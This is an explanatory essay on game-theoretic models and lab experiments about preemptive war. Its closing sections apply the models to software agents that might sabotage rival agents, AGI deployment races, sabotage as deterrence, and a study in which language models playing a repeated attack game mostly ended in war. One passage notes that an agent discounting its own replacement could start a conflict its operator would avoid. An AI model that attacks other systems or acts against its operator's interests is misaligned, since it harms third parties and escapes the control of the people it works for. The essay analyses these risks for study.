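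Balsgaard suggests that fear of starting an arms race is one reason so few countries have acquired nuclear weapons. His proof shows that this restraint is possible, but not that rivals must adopt it. The result also depends on the victim being able to respond. It therefore applies more easily to arming, where a state that falls behind can usually still build weapons, than to a disarming first strike, which leaves the victim unable to retaliate.

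Similar restraint appears in a two-period version of the model in *The strategy and technology of conflict*. A side that loses land today has more to gain and less to lose by challenging tomorrow. In a numerical example where the future matters as much as the present, neither side challenges in the first period. If they ignored the future, each would have a 20 per cent chance of challenging. But when holdings are very unequal, a strong side with little land may still challenge at once.

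The threat of retaliation becomes dangerous if the sides can misread each other. In their 2014 article *Cycles of Conflict*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky study two groups whose later generations know little about how a conflict began. One group may mistake a peaceful act for an attack and respond aggressively, and the other group then retaliates. But the more time there has been for a mistake to start the conflict, the weaker the conflict is as evidence that the other group is really hostile.

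Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the other group is always aggressive, and a 5 per cent chance in each round that someone misreads a peaceful act. If a group sees aggression in the first round, it should put the chance that the other group is always aggressive at 69 per cent. By the twelfth round, a past mistake is so likely that this estimate falls below 20 per cent, the limit for trust in the earlier example with two distinct types. A normal group will then risk a peaceful act. If the other group is normal too, this can end the fighting until the next mistake.

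### Which predictions survive?

The main predictions of the fear models depend to different degrees on their assumptions about bargaining and timing.

| Prediction | What happens in the other models |
|---|---|
| A greater advantage from striking first makes war more likely | Also true in Fearon's bargaining model and Baliga and Sjöström's challenge game, if the advantage raises the attacker's chance of winning |
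| More destructive weapons can make war more likely | Also possible when a side can concede, but because of greed |
| Fear alone can rule out peace between sides that are not greedy | Can fail if one side would rather yield than strike |
| Reassuring an opponent makes it less aggressive | Reversed when actions are substitutes, since a side that expects no resistance is more likely to issue a challenge |
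| More pacifists make peace safer | Reversed in Balsgaard's repeated game, where peace depends on retaliation |

The first prediction is the most robust, but confirming it would not show that fear is at work, because a first-strike advantage also makes attacking for gain more rewarding. The third is more distinctive but needs stronger assumptions. It is most plausible when an attack comes too quickly for the victim to yield and leaves the victim too weak to fight back. A disarming missile strike could meet both conditions, but the gradual occupation of a border region usually meets neither, because the other side has time to negotiate, withdraw or send troops.

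## Do states and people strike first out of fear?

The models show how fear alone could start a war. The best-known attempt to find out how often it has is *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), by the political scientist Dan Reiter. He called a war preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. Of the 67 wars between states since 1816 that he considered, only three met this definition: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Reiter found that even in these cases the attackers had other strong reasons to fight.

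Reiter's strict definition excludes preventive wars and wars in which a frightened state mainly wanted territory. A looser count of 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars classifies 19 to 33 per cent as preemptive or preventive, depending on the coding rules, with a best estimate of 29 per cent. This doesn't contradict Reiter, because most of the extra cases could be preventive wars.

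Reiter's explanation for the rarity is largely political. A state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose the support of allies, neutrals and its own citizens, so leaders who expect an attack may still wait for it. In the original example with payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 0, suppose this blame lowers any attacker's payoff by 2. F falls to 5 and W to 2, and the tipping point rises from 43 to 71 per cent. A fairly small political penalty can therefore keep a side from attacking even when it thinks the other side will probably attack.

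### Fear or greed in 1914 and 1967?

A decision to attack should count as evidence of fear only if the leaders expected an attack soon, thought it better to strike than to wait, and would have held back if they had been sure of peace. Historians can often document the first two conditions. The third distinguishes fear from greed, but it is harder to document because it concerns what the leaders would have done in a situation that didn't occur.

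Germany's position in 1914 seems to fit the first two conditions. Its war plan relied on defeating France before Russia could bring its full army to the front. After Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, each day of waiting made the plan less likely to work, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. But German generals had argued for years that Germany should fight Russia before the Russian army grew stronger, which is a preventive motive. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also wanted Russia to mobilise first so that Germans would see it as the aggressor. He could have wanted this whether his government feared a Russian attack or had already decided to fight. And the war began with Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia, which was not a response to any expected Serbian attack.

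The 1967 war is a better candidate. In May, Egypt moved troops into the Sinai, sent away the United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel called up its reserves but could not keep them mobilised for long without seriously damaging its economy. Striking first gave Israel a real advantage, because on 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground.

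It is less clear that Israel's leaders expected an imminent attack. American intelligence thought that Egypt was not about to strike and that Israel would win whoever moved first. Menachem Begin, who was then in the Israeli cabinet, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troop concentrations had not proved that an attack was coming. But he was defending a war of choice in Lebanon when he said this, so his remark is weak evidence of what the cabinet felt in 1967. Egypt's real intention does not settle the matter either, because in the models, a side attacks once its suspicion passes the tipping point, whether or not the suspicion is correct. The closure of the straits further complicates the case because it gave Israel a reason to fight even without fear of invasion.

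### Does it matter that preemptive wars are rare?

Some of the fear models predict that preemptive wars will be rare, so a count of three in 67 is consistent with them. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, two sides that value peace highly enough can keep it almost indefinitely. In one of the earlier examples, peace broke down about once in 30,000 periods. Fear could still affect what rivals do during peace, for example by making them buy weapons they otherwise wouldn't.

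Reiter's count does provide evidence against the idea that fear makes peace impossible for many pairs of states. War is the only equilibrium outcome for such pairs, so if there were many of them, preemptive wars should be common. Either few rivals are in that position, or they escape it by bargaining or backing down, as the models in the last section allow. The count can't distinguish between these two explanations.

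The totals don't support the models either, because a theory that predicts many preemptive wars when peace is worth little and hardly any when it is worth a lot is compatible with almost any total. A better test would look at all crises, including those that ended peacefully, and check whether attacks were more common when a side had more to lose by being attacked while it waited. It would also need to compare cases with a similar gain from attacking a peaceful opponent, because a first-strike advantage usually raises that gain too.

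### Taking away the fear

Experimenters, unlike historians, can remove the danger of attack and see whether people still strike. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, did this with a game between two strangers. Each starts with 1,500 yen, and either may press a button within 60 seconds. If neither presses it, both keep their money. A player who presses first earns nothing and pays 100 yen, while the other loses 1,000 yen and can no longer strike back.

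Almost half of the players pressed the button when both players in a pair had one, but only one of 26 did when the other player had none. A player with the only button could attack out of spite but had no attack to fear, so fear seems to explain most of the attacks when both players had buttons. This is the clearest evidence that people will attack out of fear when there is nothing to gain. But the group was small, and one attack among 26 people is consistent with a true rate of up to about 20 per cent.

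A later experiment, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), used lower stakes with 176 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. Each started with 1,000 yen (about $9), and a strike cost the attacker 100 yen and the victim 500. The instructions avoided words such as "attack" and "opponent". This time 19.3 per cent of the students pressed the button (30 per cent of the men and about 5 per cent of the women).

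The tipping points of the two games help explain these choices. Suppose that if both players press, each has an even chance of being faster. W is then halfway between the payoffs of a successful attacker and a victim.

| | 2013 experiment | 2017 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| V, neither strikes | 1,500 yen | 1,000 yen |
| F, striking a peaceful player | 1,400 yen | 900 yen |
| W, both try to strike | 950 yen | 700 yen |
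| S, staying peaceful and losing | 500 yen | 500 yen |
| Tipping point | 18% | 33% |
| Share who struck | Almost half | 19% |

In the 2013 game, so many people pressed the button to strike that striking was the sensible choice. If exactly half of the players strike, a player can expect 1,175 yen from striking and 1,000 from staying peaceful. In the 2017 game, too few people struck to make striking the better choice. Staying peaceful was worth about 904 yen on average and striking about 861, so the people who struck were more afraid than they needed to be.

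*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* presents its result as confirming that fear rather than spite drives the attacks. But everybody in this experiment had a button, so the 19.3 per cent who attacked may include some people who simply wanted to come out ahead of their partner. The experiment does show that students did not attack members of another group more often than members of their own. The experimenters divided them by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and the attack rate was 19.3 per cent whether the partner belonged to the same group or the other one. In the 2013 study, the corresponding rates were 29 and 32 per cent, not a significant difference.

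### What are the players afraid of?

Simunovic stresses in *The Preemptive Strike Game* that the players had no good reason to expect an attack, since neither could profit from one. Those who pressed the button might have suspected that their partner was spiteful. Or they might have thought that their partner, though as harmless as they were, suspected them of spite, which is the reciprocal fear that Schelling described.

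In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) tried to separate spite, the fear of spite, and trust. In their first-strike game, two players build up earnings over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses all previous earnings, has much lower earning power from then on, and can no longer retaliate. The attacker gains nothing except safety. Across four treatments, they found no pure spite but a strong fear of it. In a later article, Abbink and colleagues report that fear led up to 80 per cent of the players in this game to strike. Mutual trust, where it developed, reduced the hostility considerably.

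These results are consistent with hardly anyone being aggressive but many people thinking that others might be. They do not show that people reason through several layers of suspicion. An experiment could test this by telling both players in a pair how rarely people strike when they have nothing to fear. If attacks continued, the players would have to be worrying about each other's fear or doubting what they had been told.

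States also make decisions through groups, which may behave differently from students deciding alone. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, cite earlier research in which people became greedier when they belonged to a group and more fearful when they faced one. If so, both greed and fear could be stronger in a war between two cabinets than in these games. They designed a version of the button game with three-person groups on one or both sides to study this.

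The evidence from groups is mixed. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song 2023) reports three experiments in which participants faced a possible threat from another group. In the first, the threat made them feel intense fear and hope but did not change how often they struck. In the other two, which gave the groups leaders or a way to punish members, participants under threat tended to strike first. Fear may therefore lead a group to attack only when the group has some organisation.

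Most of these studies are small, but large ones are feasible. *Does the Presence of Immigrants Increase Perceived Threat?* compared how 1,153 Japanese participants reacted to Japanese and immigrant opponents in a new game based on the button game. A sample of that size would give a much better estimate of how many people attack when they have nothing to fear.

### Do people use the predicted cutoffs?

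Attacking out of fear is one thing, and attacking at the point where global games predict it is another. The main early test is *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), by Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels. It imitated a speculative attack on a currency. Players in groups of 15 chose between a safe payment and a risky one that paid only if enough others chose it too. In some sessions everyone knew how much the risky option could pay, and in others each player had only a private estimate. (The speculators gain by acting together, so the risky option corresponds to peace in a stag hunt, and the safe one to attack.)

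Most players in both kinds of session followed a threshold strategy, as the theory assumes. Public information allows several outcomes in theory, but laboratory groups with public information still tended to settle on a single cutoff, usually between the global-game prediction and the cutoff that would have been best for the group. Players with public information also took the risk somewhat more readily than those with private estimates. In *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, Khan (2017) describes the difference between the two kinds of session as small but significant.

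According to Khan, a 2007 experiment by Antonio Cabrales and others came closer to Carlsson and van Damme's setting by sending each player a noisy signal of the payoffs. In the main version, behaviour converged to the risk-dominant outcome after 50 periods, but the prediction did not hold in every version. The data suggested that players reached the equilibrium by learning over repeated rounds rather than by reasoning, and governments in a crisis do not have that many rounds to learn from.

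In *Sentiments, Strategic Uncertainty, and Information Structures in Coordination Games* (2020), Isabel Trevino and Michal Szkup report a more serious problem for the theory. They varied the precision of players' private signals and found that, as the signals became very precise, players moved towards the outcome that was best for both of them instead of the risk-dominant one. The theory predicts the opposite, and its strongest results about fear depend on this limiting case. If governments behave the same way, better private intelligence would calm their fears, even when attack is risk-dominant.

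The button games also support this conclusion, though less directly. Both have tipping points below one half, which makes attack risk-dominant, yet four-fifths of the players in the 2017 experiment did not attack. This is consistent with the theory because everybody knew the exact payoffs, but it shows that risk dominance alone is a poor guide to what people do in a single encounter.

### Fear when costs are private

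In Baliga and Sjöström's models, each side knows its own cost of attacking but not the other's. Experimenters have tested this version too. In 2015, 101 students in Mexico City played a conflict game for 12 paid rounds, with a new partner each time. Each player's cost of attacking was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 95 points. A player who attacked a peaceful opponent gained 10 points, minus this cost, and the opponent lost 85.

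Only players with a cost below 10, about one in ten, would attack someone they knew to be peaceful. In equilibrium, fear spreads until everyone with a cost below 47.5 attacks, which is half of all players. The students attacked 36 per cent of the time, far more than greed can explain but well short of the prediction.

One possible reason is that fear stopped spreading too early. If opponents attack 36 per cent of the time, attacking is the better choice at any cost below about 37, and 39 per cent of players have costs that low. The students' average behaviour was therefore close to the best response to how others actually behaved. They seem to have been about as frightened as their experience justified, and less frightened than an endless chain of reasoning would have made them.

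Khan used a simpler version with 160 students at the University of Birmingham, who earned about £7 on average from the game. Players had low, medium or high costs. Pairs who could exchange free-form messages before choosing chose the aggressive action less often. Communication reduced aggression even in the version meant to satisfy the multiplier condition, under which everyone should attack if they can't communicate.

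This supports the general claim that talk can reduce fear, but it doesn't confirm Baliga and Sjöström's explanation, in which fairly tough players separate themselves by talking like hawks. Free-form messages could have worked in simpler ways, for example by letting people make promises they were reluctant to break.

Khan's payoffs also make the prediction of certain war rather fragile. Half of the players had high costs. In the version meant to make everyone attack, a high-cost player who expected only the other two types to attack would average 8.5 points whether he attacked or not. He would have no reason to join in, so an experiment with these payoffs can't be a hard test of the multiplier condition.

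The theory of provocation predicted behavior less well. The students in Mexico City also played versions with a third player who knew one side's cost and could send both sides a public message. In theory, a provocateur's messages should reveal something about that cost and make both sides more aggressive, while a peacemaker's should have no effect. The results in the first half of the experiment were nearly the reverse.

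| Third player | Share of choices that were attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Wants peace | 19% |
| Wants to provoke a conflict | 34% |

Players tended to follow the messages even though they contained no information about costs. A public suggestion, whoever sent it, seems to have given each side an idea of what the other would do. Provocateurs sent peaceful messages about half the time, so they had little effect overall. Khan also tested provocation and found that it did not significantly increase aggression. A public call for calm may therefore be more useful than the theory predicts, at least among people who have no history of deceiving each other.

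### What if the danger lies in the future?

Some laboratory attacks that look preemptive are better described as preventive. In Abbink and colleagues' arms-race experiment, only a player with more rockets than the opponent could strike successfully, so a player who was ahead was safe for the moment but risked the opponent catching up in a later round.

The experiment involved 228 students at Monash University in Australia, who earned A$31.50 on average. The experimenters varied whether players could see each other's rockets, whether one started half a rocket ahead, and whether they could trade.

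| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Same head start, with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

Many players struck as soon as it was safe. In the basic version, one player gained a lead in 17 pairs, and in nine of these the leader struck at once. But three of the 13 strikes came in the final round, when the leader had nothing left to fear, so spite or curiosity must explain some of them.

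Players struck more often when the lead was small. In the version with a head start, 15 of the 21 strikes came when the players were half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half. A player with a comfortable lead could wait to see what the other did. This resembles Chassang and Padro i Miquel's finding that peace can be easier to keep when one side is overwhelmingly strong. But the players created these gaps themselves, so the more peaceful pairs may also have been more willing to let a large gap develop.

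Players struck far less often when they could trade, as the models would predict if trade made peace more valuable. In each round, they could bargain over A$7, which they usually split equally, instead of earning between A$1.70 and A$3.40 from a lottery. Bargaining may also have built trust, so the extra money may not explain the whole effect.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, removed the fear of attack. A rising player and a declining player divide a prize worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. The rising player proposes each division, and only the declining player can start a war. The winner takes both prizes, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by C. If the declining player's present chance of winning is P, fighting now is worth 2P − C. Waiting is worth at most 1, because the rising player will later be strong enough to keep all of the second prize. The theory therefore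 predicts war whenever 2P − C is greater than 1. With P at 80 per cent and C at 0.3, fighting is worth 1.3.

Players fought less often when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising player could make a binding promise about the second division, and when the two could talk or met repeatedly. These differences were much less sharp than the theory predicts. Very high costs of fighting almost eliminated war if the rising player offered as much as possible at the start, while low costs made war more common. In the laboratory, then, making war more destructive can deter a preventive attack. But the rising player in this game cannot strike at all, so the experiment does not measure the danger that destructive weapons create by making a surprise attack worse.

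### Do more destructive weapons lead to more attacks?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. In Abbink and colleagues' arms race, for example, a successful strike did the same damage in all four versions.

The nearest evidence comes from comparing the two button experiments. In the version with two groups, about 30 per cent of players struck when the victim's loss was 1,000 yen, and 19 per cent did when it was 500 yen. Striking cost the attacker 100 yen in both, so the temptation to strike a peaceful partner was unchanged. The difference is in the direction that strategic risk predicts, and *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* had suggested beforehand that a smaller loss might weaken fear. But the studies also differed in their participants, starting money and time to decide. Even a controlled comparison would test only the effect of harm to the victim, while an equal build-up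 also increases what an attacker loses by striking.

A proper test would assign pairs at random to different levels of destruction and give each player a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the value of peace. The payoffs could come from the three-level example in the section on weapons. Adding 20 to each would prevent losses without changing the players' incentives. Peace would then be worth 30, and the war payoffs would be as follows.

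| Weapons | F | W | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 27.5 | 24.5 | 22.5 |
| More | 27 | 24 | 20 |
| Extreme destruction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

If Chassang and Padro i Miquel are right, attacks should be more common in the second row than in the first, and almost disappear in the third. A second set of pairs, who knew the value of peace exactly, would show whether private doubt caused the increase from the first row to the second.

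## What follows for automated agents that gain by striking first?

The two sides in the peace condition need not be governments. Suppose two companies each run a software agent that can delete the other agent's data or lock it out of its servers. Then F is an agent's payoff from sabotaging an unsuspecting rival, W is its payoff when both attack at once, S is its payoff when the rival catches it off guard, and V is its payoff from continuing to work undisturbed.

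S depends partly on the agent's design. A strike that disables the agent does great harm if nothing else can finish its task. If another program can take over within a minute, the agent loses little and has little reason to preempt. This assumes that the agent's only goal is to finish the task, which its designers may intend but can't guarantee.

### How do speed, backups and short horizons matter?

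Peace can last under strategic risk if V is greater than F + W − S. In an earlier example, peace yields 1.2 per period and δ is 0.9, so V is 12, just above the required 11. The table changes one feature of that example at a time. The payoffs are assumed, so the results are inferences from Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, not findings about real agents.

| Change | V | F | W | S | V must exceed | Can peace last? |
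|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 11 | Yes |
| Victims respond in half the time | 12 | 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Victims take half as long again to respond | 12 | 8.5 | 4 | −2 | 14.5 | No |
| A first strike disables the victim for good | 12 | 9.7 | 4 | −3.6 | 17.3 | No |
| Backups help only a side caught by surprise | 12 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| Backups help equally in any war | 12 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 13 | No |
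| 5 per cent chance of replacement each period | 8.3 | 5.8 | 2.8 | −1.2 | 9.8 | No |

V is above F in every row, so peace could last in all of them under common knowledge.

Speed matters because it affects how long a victim takes to respond. In the example, surprise lasts one period, during which the attacker gains 3 and the victim loses 4 compared with open war. If surprise lasts 50% longer, both figures grow by 50%. Faster computers needn't change this balance if they speed up attack and defence alike. But they may leave no time to negotiate or give way, which is how frightened sides avoid war in some rival models.

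In the row with a disarming strike, the attacker gets 0.7 in each later period because nobody opposes it, and the victim gets nothing. This raises F and lowers S, which increases both greed and fear.

Backups make it safer to wait if they mainly rescue a side caught by surprise, because they raise S. But if they help just as much in a war that their owner starts, they have the same drawback as a missile shield, because the owner has less to fear from retaliation. Extra copies of an agent have the same two effects, and they protect it only if one attack can't disable them all, as it might if they share a security flaw.

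Using copies of the same program on opposing sides could reduce each side's doubt about the other's estimate of the payoffs. If the copies read the same data, they would reach the same estimate. If both also knew this, neither would have to worry about the other's private error, and peace would require only that V be at least F. Agents from different companies that read their own logs would be more likely to reach different estimates, so each would still have to worry about the other's error.

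An agent may also care less about the future than its operator does, because the operator might replace it. If the agent gives no weight to what happens after that, a 5 per cent risk of replacement in each period cuts V, the value it places on peace, from 12 to 8.3. The value that peace must exceed falls only from 11 to 9.8, so V is now too low. The operator, who keeps the servers, still values peace at 12. The agent could therefore start a war that its operator would want to avoid.

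### Would better sensors remove the fear?

A more accurate estimate of the payoffs doesn't help by itself, because a side at the cutoff still sees even odds of an attack. A sensor that shows what the other side is preparing to do seems more promising. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2026) studies a stag hunt in which both players first prepare an action and then get a noisy signal of what the other has prepared. Each can go ahead or call for a fresh start, which delays the payoffs slightly. The prepared actions are carried out only once both players agree to go ahead.

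Kuhle also assumes that each player occasionally prepares for peace by mistake. If the signals are accurate enough and the loss from starting over is small enough, play almost always ends in peace, even when attack is risk-dominant. Preparing for peace carries little risk, because a player can refuse to go ahead if it sees preparations for an attack.

Inspection can greatly reduce how sure a side must be of its opponent before it chooses peace. Kuhle requires positive payoffs, so we add 1 to each payoff in the original example, which makes V, F, W and S 11, 8, 5 and 1. Without inspection, a side stays peaceful only if it is at least 57 per cent sure that its opponent will too. With inspection, suppose the signals are right 99 per cent of the time and each fresh start reduces the payoffs by 1 per cent. By Kuhle's formula, a side should then prepare for peace if there is more than a 5.2 per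 cent chance in each round that its opponent is doing the same and is willing to go ahead. If the signals are right 99.9 per cent of the time and each fresh start reduces the payoffs by 0.1 per cent, a chance of about 0.5 per cent is enough.

The result depends on the veto. If either player can force the plans through without loss, mutual attack is an equilibrium again, however accurate the signals. Mutual attack can remain an equilibrium even when forcing the plans through brings a small loss. In one of Kuhle's examples, the signals are right 99 per cent of the time, and players who have prepared to attack force the plans through whenever they see signs of peace. The veto works reliably if a player loses more by forcing the plans through than a successful surprise attack is worth.

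A surprise attack does not require the victim's consent, so better sensors alone would still leave two software agents with a reason to fear each other if either could strike at will. Sensors would do more to reduce that fear if every attack involved a delay that gave the other agent time to block it. This is an inference from Kuhle's model, which covers two abstract players, not computer networks.

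### What if each side could read the other's code?

Software allows a kind of commitment that governments can't make. Suppose each agent runs a program that stays peaceful if the other agent's program is identical and attacks otherwise. Two such agents keep the peace and get 10 each in the original example. If one side installs a different program, the other attacks, and that side gets at most 4. Peace holds even if a surprise attack would be worth 12, because no side that passes the check can carry one out. Peace now requires only that V exceed W.

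This calculation is an inference from the payoffs, but earlier work has studied the general idea. Kuhle cites Bachi and colleagues (2019), in which players see each other's strategies unless the opponent gives up some payoff to deceive them, and Block and Levine (2016), in which players get noisy signals of each other's codes of conduct. In both, an observable strategy works as a conditional commitment, which makes more equilibria possible. Verified code could therefore make peace possible where it otherwise wouldn't be, but it wouldn't guarantee peace, because two programs that always attack would still be in equilibrium.

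The check has to establish that the program each side reads is the one that will run, that nobody can replace it afterwards, and that the owner has no second agent waiting elsewhere. Both sides must also know that both have passed. If each side receives its confirmation privately, and confirmations can get lost, the two sides may fail to act together even after exchanging many messages, like the players in Rubinstein's electronic mail game.

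A one-line rule is easy to verify, but large language models, the programs behind modern chatbots, are hard to verify because an inspector cannot predict what a model will do in a crisis by reading the billions of numbers inside it. It may be easier to verify a limit on what such agents can do, such as a lock on the systems they would need for an attack.

### Does shared ruin deter?

Some first moves endanger everyone, including the side that makes them. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do all human intellectual work. Tan argues that the risk of catastrophe does not slow such a race, however severe the catastrophe would be.

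Let A be the value of a safe system to the side that deploys it first, q the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and D the damage that an unsafe system does to each side. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

Leader: qA − (1 − q)D − I

Follower: −(1 − q)D.

The expected damage is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a side compares them. Leading is better than following whenever A is above I/q. Suppose q is 0.5, I is 10 and D is 100. A side would then rather lead than follow if the system is worth more than 20, but deploying it has a positive expected payoff only if it is worth more than 120. If D rises to 1,000, the second threshold rises to 1,020 and the first stays at 20. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

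Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a side that does not attack survives. Its payoff from waiting is about 0 instead of −(1 − q)D, so the damage no longer cancels and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

Greater danger can even speed up the race if each side believes its own system would be safer than its rival's. Suppose a side puts its own chance of success at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4. It then expects to prevent damage of 0.1 × D by deploying first. The value above which it prefers to lead falls from 20 to 10 if D is 50, and to 0 if D is 100.

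The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the first side waits. Tan compares attacking with being attacked, so the damage drops out of the preemptive incentive, W − S. It stays in the predatory incentive, F − V, because both sides avoid the damage if neither deploys. In the next table, the system is worth 60, q and I are as before, mutual restraint is worth 0, and each side is equally likely to come first if both try to deploy.

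| Damage to each side, D | F | W | S | V must exceed | Can restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 20 | No |
| 50 | −5 | −15 | −25 | 5 | Only under common knowledge |
| 100 | −30 | −40 | −50 | −20 | Yes, in both cases |

In this version, a greater shared danger makes restraint easier to keep. Tan cites a similar result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who find that two sides can cooperate if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way, so the disagreement is about whether the sides can still stop. In Tan's own model, more time for safety research makes the system safer, so waiting helps unless only one side does it. If research halves the remaining danger each year, q rises from 0.5 after one year to 0.75 after two, and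 the expected damage to each side falls from 50 to 25 when D is 100.

Tan's two remedies change the leader's and follower's payoffs by different amounts. The first requires the leader to post a large sum in advance, which it forfeits if it deploys a system without a safety certificate. In the model, the penalty would have to be 2D to align the race with the two sides' joint interests. Nobody could pay that if D is global ruin, so Tan thinks this remedy suits smaller disasters better. The second remedy is to share the prize, which lowers F and raises S. With D at 100, the follower would need about 45 per cent of the prize.

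Tan also expects monitoring to work only for a time. A side has no reason to hurry while it sees that its rival is years from success, but once it sees that the rival is close, it may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a different deterrent in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). States would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to giving a rival sole control of a decisive AI system. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

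The saboteur's motive is mainly preventive. Its rival may have no plan to attack, but will be much stronger if the project succeeds. The saboteur is in the position of the declining state in Fearon's bargaining model. The motive becomes preemptive only when the saboteur expects its rival to strike soon, either with the new system or with sabotage of its own.

The threat of sabotage can deter a side that would race out of greed. If mutual restraint is worth 10 and racing ahead of a restrained rival is worth 12, a side gains by racing, but it no longer does if the prospect of sabotage cuts the 12 to 8. In Tan's model too, the loss from sabotage doesn't cancel out, because it falls on the side that launches. If sabotage stops a launch with probability k before the system has any effect, the value at which a side prefers to lead rises from I/q to I/[(1 − k)q]. In the example where I/q is 20,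 that value rises to 40 if sabotage succeeds half the time and to 80 if it succeeds three times out of four.

But the same tools can also carry out an unprovoked attack, which makes fear worse if the victim can't recover. With V still at 10, F at 8 and W at 4, suppose a surprise campaign of sabotage leaves its victim with −3. Peace must then be worth more than 15 to survive strategic risk, and it fails because it is worth only 10. If the victim can restore its systems and end up with 3, peace need only be worth more than 9, so it holds. A threat of sabotage is therefore safer when both sides' projects can survive it, but it also deters less.

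Sabotage through computer networks gives both sides another reason to act early. A saboteur usually depends on hidden access that its target may discover and close. If it expects to lose that access soon, it may attack before it is sure that the target has crossed any red line. The target may also want to finish its project, or disable the saboteur, before the attack comes.

Critics have questioned whether states could detect a dangerous project in time and whether sabotage would delay it for long. Late detection leaves the reward for racing high. False alarms lower V, because a state that expects its rivals to sabotage even its harmless projects gains less from holding back. If sabotage delays a project by only a few months, F may hardly fall, while each side still has to fear the other's attacks.

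### What if somebody else is watching?

The peace condition assumes that both sides know who is in the game. On an open computer network, an agent can't be sure that it has found every other agent. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) asks how this affects arguments for striking first. Dam starts from the "Dark Forest", an idea named after a novel by Liu Cixin, which holds that a civilization should immediately destroy any other it detects. Ten of the 16 analyses of such decisions that Dam examined assume that all the players are known.

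In Dam's model, an agent that has located another can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The first agent's goal is to survive for as many steps as possible. In the main example, the other agent is a known aggressor that will attack in every later step, with a 99 per cent chance of success each time. The first agent's strike has a 90 per cent chance of success. If it is not attacked, the first agent has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each step.

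Over the first step and two later ones, the agent can expect to be present for 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, a difference of 0.722. An unseen agent could reverse this. It might destroy the aggressor anyway, then help the first agent if it had held back and attack it if it had struck. In that case, holding back would be better by almost 0.9 steps. Let w be the chance of that situation. Striking and holding back are equally good when

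0.722 × (1 − w) = 0.9 × w,

which gives w = 0.445. Striking is better as long as the chance that any unseen agent acts is no higher than this, whatever else the agent believes. Above it, some beliefs favour striking and others favour holding back.

The threshold falls as the agent looks further ahead.

| Later steps | Threshold for striking | Threshold if unseen agents never help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
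| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

In the 200 steps that follow, striking adds only about seven steps to the agent's expected survival, because the agent would probably not last long anyway. An unseen helper that made its survival almost certain could add nearly 180 steps. The steep fall in the middle column therefore depends on the possibility of such a helper. Without that possibility, the threshold stays close to one half.

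Dam proves that the threshold is below one half for every course of action if an unseen agent could be near enough to reply at once. An argument for striking that ignores unseen agents therefore fails if there is an even chance that one of them acts, unless the striker knows that every alternative would destroy it. The threshold is higher if replies take time. With six later steps, it rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if no reply can arrive before the fifth. Software agents on the same network probably can't count on such a delay.

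The same limit applies to arguments for holding back or collaborating, so this isn't an argument for restraint. Unseen agents can even make a strike safer. In another of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the striker to a weak attacker, whose attack leads a stronger one to choose a different target. The striker's expected survival rises from 1.97 to 4.87 steps out of seven. An agent would need some evidence about who else is likely to be watching, and what they want, before it could use Dam's result to decide what to do.

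### Do language models attack out of fear?

Researchers have begun to put language models into games like these. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini) played against copies of themselves. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game, as in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model. Each game lasted at most ten periods, but in most versions the agents were not told this. The instructions ranked the outcomes without giving numbers.

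| Version | Games that ended in war | One attacker | Several attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 52 of 80 (65%) | 25 | 27 |
| Three agents | 65 of 80 (81%) | 14 | 51 |
| Two agents, known end | 80 of 80 (100%) | 28 | 52 |
| Two agents with messages | 34 of 80 (43%) | 27 | 7 |

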